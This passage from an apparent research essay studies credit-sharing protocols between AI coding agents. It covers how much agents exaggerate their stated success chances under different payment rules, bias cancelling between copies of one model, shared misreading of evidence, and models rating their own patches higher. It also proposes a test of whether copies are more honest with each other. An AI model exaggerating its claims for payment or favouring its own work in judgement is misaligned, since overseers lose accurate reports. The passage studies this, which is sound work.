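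Agents may also exaggerate by a different amount under the linear pool. Zhou and colleagues' agents could gain a whole place by crossing a threshold, as claimants can under winner-take-all. Under the linear pool, each extra point brings half a unit, with no threshold. Agents might exaggerate less because each step gains so little, or more because every step gains something. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kaddour and colleagues had two agents divide a disputed item, so their figures don't show which would happen.

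### Two copies of one model

When both claimants are copies of one model, some errors cancel. Suppose each agent states how likely its patch was to work, and the protocol uses the earlier formula for two separate chances, a(1 − b) to b(1 − a). If A's true chance was 50% and B's was 20%, the odds are 4 to 1 in A's favour. If both are overconfident and state 80% and 50%, the odds are still 4 to 1, because the bias multiplied each agent's own odds of success by four and left their ratio unchanged. Agents built on different models have different biases, and only the part they share cancels.

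Mistakes about the evidence don't cancel in this way. Copies of a model that read the same merge record tend to misread it in the same way, and even different models can share mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether an attempt would succeed before any patch existed. All three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Models told to look for problems all agreed in only 44% of cases, but 38% of their shared predictions were right.

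A model may also favour work that resembles its own. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than patches from other developers' models. This preference matters a great deal when a dispute is between a GPT patch and a Gemini patch, but not when both patches come from GPT. Gemini 3 Pro, however, rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own. This may partly reflect good judgement, since GPT's patches did succeed more often.

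Copies might be more honest with each other than with strangers, because each can expect the other to reason as it does. In the running example, if both are honest under the linear pool, A gets 55 units and B gets 45. If both exaggerate, each gets 50. Before seeing any evidence, a copy doesn't know which side it will be on, so it expects 50 units whether both are honest or both exaggerate. If it cares even slightly about the right agent being paid, it should prefer that both be honest. But once B has seen that its evidence is weak, it would gain five units if both exaggerated. It may also doubt that A, with stronger evidence, would still reason the same way.

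Zhou and colleagues put two copies of each model in the same market but didn't examine whether an agent exaggerated less when its rival was a copy of itself. A direct test would give the same disputes, with identical payments, to pairs of copies and pairs of different models, and tell only half of the agents which model they faced. If copies were more honest only when they knew they faced a copy, the cause would be their reasoning about each other rather than a habit of the model.
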